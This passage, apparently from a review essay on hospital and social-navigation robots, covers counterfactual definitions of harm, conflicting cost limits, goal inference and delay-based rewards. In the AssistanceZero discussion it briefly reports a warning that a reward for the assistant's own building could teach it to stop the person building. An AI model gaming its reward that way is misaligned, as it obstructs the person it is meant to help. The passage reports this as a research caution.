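Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but half of the people the second treatment kills would have survived without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient, while the first treatment's is zero.

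An average delay can hide harm in the same way. If the robot waits, saving half of the people at a door 4 seconds and delaying the other half by 4 seconds, the average delay is zero, but the expected harm is 2 seconds. Richens and colleagues would subtract a multiple of the harm from U, so that benefits to some people don't fully cancel harms to others.

They also prove that objectives based only on outcomes, including total reward, can't reliably avoid harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best policy needlessly harmful, even after retraining. The proof covers single decisions and requires a default action and at least two others whose outcomes matter to the person. It shows that such a change exists, but not that a hospital is likely to encounter one in practice.

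#### Rival definitions

Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action never causes harm, so the choice of default can make a robot seem harmless when it isn't. If the default is to stop, a robot that stops in a doorway counts as harming nobody. The cost used by Hirose and colleagues has the same weakness.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative action would have caused a better one. This definition separates harming from failing to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, a robot that doesn't open a door might harm a nurse only on a ward where the robots always do.

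Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also handles cases where two causes compete. They borrow the example of a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack shows no harm, because he would have died anyway. The same problem arises if robot A stops in a doorway and delays a nurse, and robot B, just behind, would have stopped there if A hadn't. Removing either robot leaves the nurse just as late, so the comparison shows that neither delayed her. Their definition holds fixed the fact that B never reached the doorway, and so identifies A as the cause of the delay.

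Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complex version of their own formula. They object that the rival definition sometimes implies harm where there is none, and that it takes too much computation for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the definition is intractable in general, but expect that the models people need will be small.

Comparing options in pairs causes another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three ways of managing tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

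| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on none than on weak ones. A hospital that compared each update to a robot's software only with the previous version could fall into the same cycle. It could approve every update and end up with a robot that leaves most people worse off than the original did. Comparing every version with one fixed baseline prevents such cycles because each version then has a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three antibiotic options.

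#### Harm that data cannot settle

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring counterfactual harm into training. They subtract a penalty proportional to the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. With normally distributed outcomes, the rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu' - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

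where μ and σ are the mean and spread of outcomes under the chosen action, μ′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The correlation ρ measures how far the same people do well under both actions.

Nobody can observe ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions, because each person experiences only one of them. Suppose waiting at the door saves people one second on average compared with driving on, with a standard deviation of two seconds under each action. Waiting then makes 36% of people worse off if ρ is 0, but 13% if ρ is 0.9. Data from real trips would fit both values of ρ equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. In a simulator, the designer can run each person through both actions and calculate ρ, but the result is only as accurate as the simulated people.

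### When one harm buys off another

Goals also determine how much of one harm a person would accept to avoid another. Suppose someone has to wait while the robot comes through a narrow stretch of corridor 4 m long. At 0.5 m/s it takes 8 seconds and has a 5% chance of startling them. At 1 m/s it takes 4 seconds and the chance is 15%. (These chances are invented.) If avoiding a startle is worth k seconds of waiting to this person, the total costs are

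$$\text{slow: } 8 + 0.05k, \qquad \text{fast: } 4 + 0.15k$$

The two passes are equal at k = 40. A nurse hurrying to an alarm might have a k of 10, which makes the fast pass better for her (5.5 against 8.5). For a patient who could fall, k might be 200, which makes the slow pass much better (18 against 34). The nurse might also accept a gap of 0.3 m if she would otherwise have to stand aside for five seconds.

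The October 2026 reward of Van Der Meer and colleagues has fixed weights, so it trades progress against closeness in the same way for everyone. In *SINRL* (2025), each simulated person near the robot gives it a separate score, and the designer can weight each score differently. But the score penalises any difference between the robot's speed and the person's. A robot that blocks a doorway while a man stands waiting therefore incurs no such penalty, because both are still, and it starts to incur one when it drives away.

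A CMDP with a separate limit on each cost doesn't need exchange rates between them, but the limits can conflict. Suppose the hospital allows at most an 8% chance of startling someone in the narrow stretch and at most 5 seconds of delay. If the chance of startling someone rises linearly with speed, the robot must drive no faster than 0.65 m/s to meet the startle limit and no slower than 0.8 m/s to meet the delay limit. Alternating between speeds doesn't help, because no mixture keeps both averages within their limits.

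The only policy that satisfies both limits is to stay at the charging station, where the robot startles and delays nobody but makes no deliveries. If the hospital also requires a minimum number of deliveries, no policy meets all three requirements. An algorithm that raises the weight on any cost over its limit would keep raising both weights without finding a solution.

Knowing what people want can resolve this conflict. If the delay limit applied only to people in a hurry and the startle limit only to people who are unsteady, the robot could drive fast past the nurse and slowly past the patient. The two limits would still conflict for an unsteady person in a hurry.

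### When the goal is wrong, or changes

Assuming that people pursue their goals efficiently is often a poor approximation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared models of people building houses in the video game Minecraft. After three minutes, a model trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible had completed 79% of a house, while real people had completed 25%. The model also predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated recorded players predicted those actions much better, and adding some planning to the imitation brought the building speed close to that of real people.

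People also act against their own interests. A patient may want to walk again but ask for the wheelchair every morning because walking hurts. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that she prefers the wheelchair, and a robot that acted on this would bring it before she asked. Overruling her for her own good has the problems of paternalism described earlier. Beckers and colleagues leave open whose utility should count, and say that one might use the parent's when deciding whether a child is harmed by not getting ice cream.

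People's goals can change, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. Suppose a resident sets off for therapy, and each step she takes multiplies the odds that she is going there by 2.7, as in the doorway example. Starting from even odds, the probability reaches 99.8% after six steps. If she then changes her mind and turns back, it takes another six steps to return to even odds, and an escort robot might keep urging her toward therapy meanwhile. Allowing a 5% chance of a new goal before every step cuts this to about three steps, but the robot always stays slightly uncertain about people whose goals haven't changed.

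Better inference about people usually requires observing them more. A laser scanner can supply positions for a movement model, but Bao and colleagues' method needs a camera that records people's posture, and learning what someone values may take weeks of records.

### Asking, obeying and fixed rules

The simplest way to find out what the man in the doorway wants is to ask him. Suppose blocking him costs 20 seconds if he wants to leave, moving away costs the robot 5 seconds, and asking costs 2 seconds. With a probability b that he wants to leave, the expected costs are

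$$\text{stay: } 20b, \qquad \text{move: } 5, \qquad \text{ask: } 2 + 5b$$

At b = 0.3 these are 6, 5 and 3.5, so asking is best. Asking remains best for b between about 0.13 and 0.6. The robot should stay if b is lower and move without asking if b is higher. This assumes he hears the question and the robot understands his answer.

*Socially-Aware Robot Navigation Enhanced by Bidirectional Natural Language Conversations* (2024) rewards a robot when its request matches the path a pedestrian is already taking, and also when its own plan fits a pedestrian's request. The first reward could teach the robot to ask people to do what they were going to do anyway.

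A robot can obey a refusal without a model of human goals. If a patient tells it to go away, it can leave without knowing whether she is tired, angry or expecting a visitor. But she refuses only after the robot has bothered her, and the man in the doorway may wait without saying anything.

A fixed rule, such as never stopping in a doorway, protects the silent man too. In the example, the rule delays the robot by 5 seconds every time, while a robot that always knew what he wanted would lose 1.5 seconds on average. Even a perfect goal model would therefore save only 3.5 seconds per encounter, and a hospital might reasonably decide that this isn't worth using a camera to analyse people's bodies. Rules can also take in some context without any guess about goals. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* penalises a collision most when the pedestrian was visible ahead and the robot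 kept advancing when, under the reward, it should have stopped.

No simple rule covers the patient who felt insulted when the robot waited for him. Complaints might capture this kind of harm, because he can explain what he wanted and why the robot's behaviour bothered him. They arrive too late and too rarely to serve as a cost at each step, but a designer can learn from them that a rule is missing.

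A fixed rule, along with obeying refusals, seems the better default for doorways and similar places. Goal inference is more useful where the right action differs greatly from person to person and a mistake is easy to undo, as when a robot fetches things for someone it sees every day.

### What a model-free learner can use

Model-free reinforcement learning does badly when it has to discover people's goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants to help build Minecraft houses without showing them the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of a house with 200 building actions. With an assistant trained by proximal policy optimisation, the common model-free method, the person completed 72% with 203 actions, and the assistant contributed nothing. Most of the assistant's actions were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing,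 much like the robot that stays at its charging station.

AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, trains a network to predict the plan and the person's actions, and uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. With this assistant, the simulated person completed 80% of the plan with 158 actions. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. One attempt to fix the model-free assistant rewarded it only for its own building, and the researchers warn that this could teach it to stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

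A designer can keep model-free learning, train the goal predictor separately, and give its estimate to the policy as another input. Bao and colleagues take this approach with movement. Their network turns people's poses and the layout of the space into a compact description, which a reinforcement learning policy uses to steer. Their method outperformed the ones they compared it with. But a policy will learn to use such information only if doing so increases its reward. If the reward covers only collisions and distance, even a perfect estimate of the man's goal won't make the robot leave the doorway.

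A robot can learn to disturb people's paths less without inferring their goals, if it trains with simulated people. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) simulates pedestrians as if forces pulled them towards their goals and pushed them away from other people and the robot. At each step, the software calculates where each pedestrian would go next with and without the push from the robot, and penalises the robot for the distance between the two positions. A model-free learner trained with this penalty disturbed pedestrians' paths less than the other methods in most of the test scenarios.

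This works only if the simulated people are realistic. Agrawal and colleagues fitted the robot's push to recordings of real pedestrians, which cut the average error in predicted positions to 0.59 m, from 0.75 m when the robot was treated as another pedestrian. But they used only recordings without obstacles, so none showed people waiting at a door.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measure delay over whole trips. They train self-driving cars to choose routes through simulated cities. After each simulated day, the software removes one car, runs the day again, and adds up how much time the other vehicles would have saved:

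$$r_i = -e_i - \beta \sum_{j \ne i} \big(e_j - e_j^{\,\text{without } i}\big)$$

Here e is a vehicle's travel time and β is the weight on delays to others. In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, where 40% of the vehicles drove themselves, self-driving cars rewarded only for shortening their own trips increased other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%. Adding the term for delays to others reduced that increase to 1.1% and also shortened the self-driving cars' own trips. A larger β could help human drivers further, but it slowed the self-driving cars and traffic as a whole.

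The method takes a lot of computation. Repeating each of 10,000 days once for each of 400 cars would require 4 million extra runs, though applying the term only to the cars that affect traffic most worked about as well. Removing one vehicle at a time also misses joint blockages, such as the two robots that would both have stopped in the same doorway.

Replaying recordings of real people avoids having to simulate them, but rules out this kind of cost. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trains a robot among pedestrians who follow the paths they took in a video, whatever the robot does. The policy also worked well among pedestrians who did react, and performed better overall than policies trained with simulated behaviour. This suggests that realistic paths may matter more than realistic reactions for learning to avoid people, although a delay cost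 still needs people who react.
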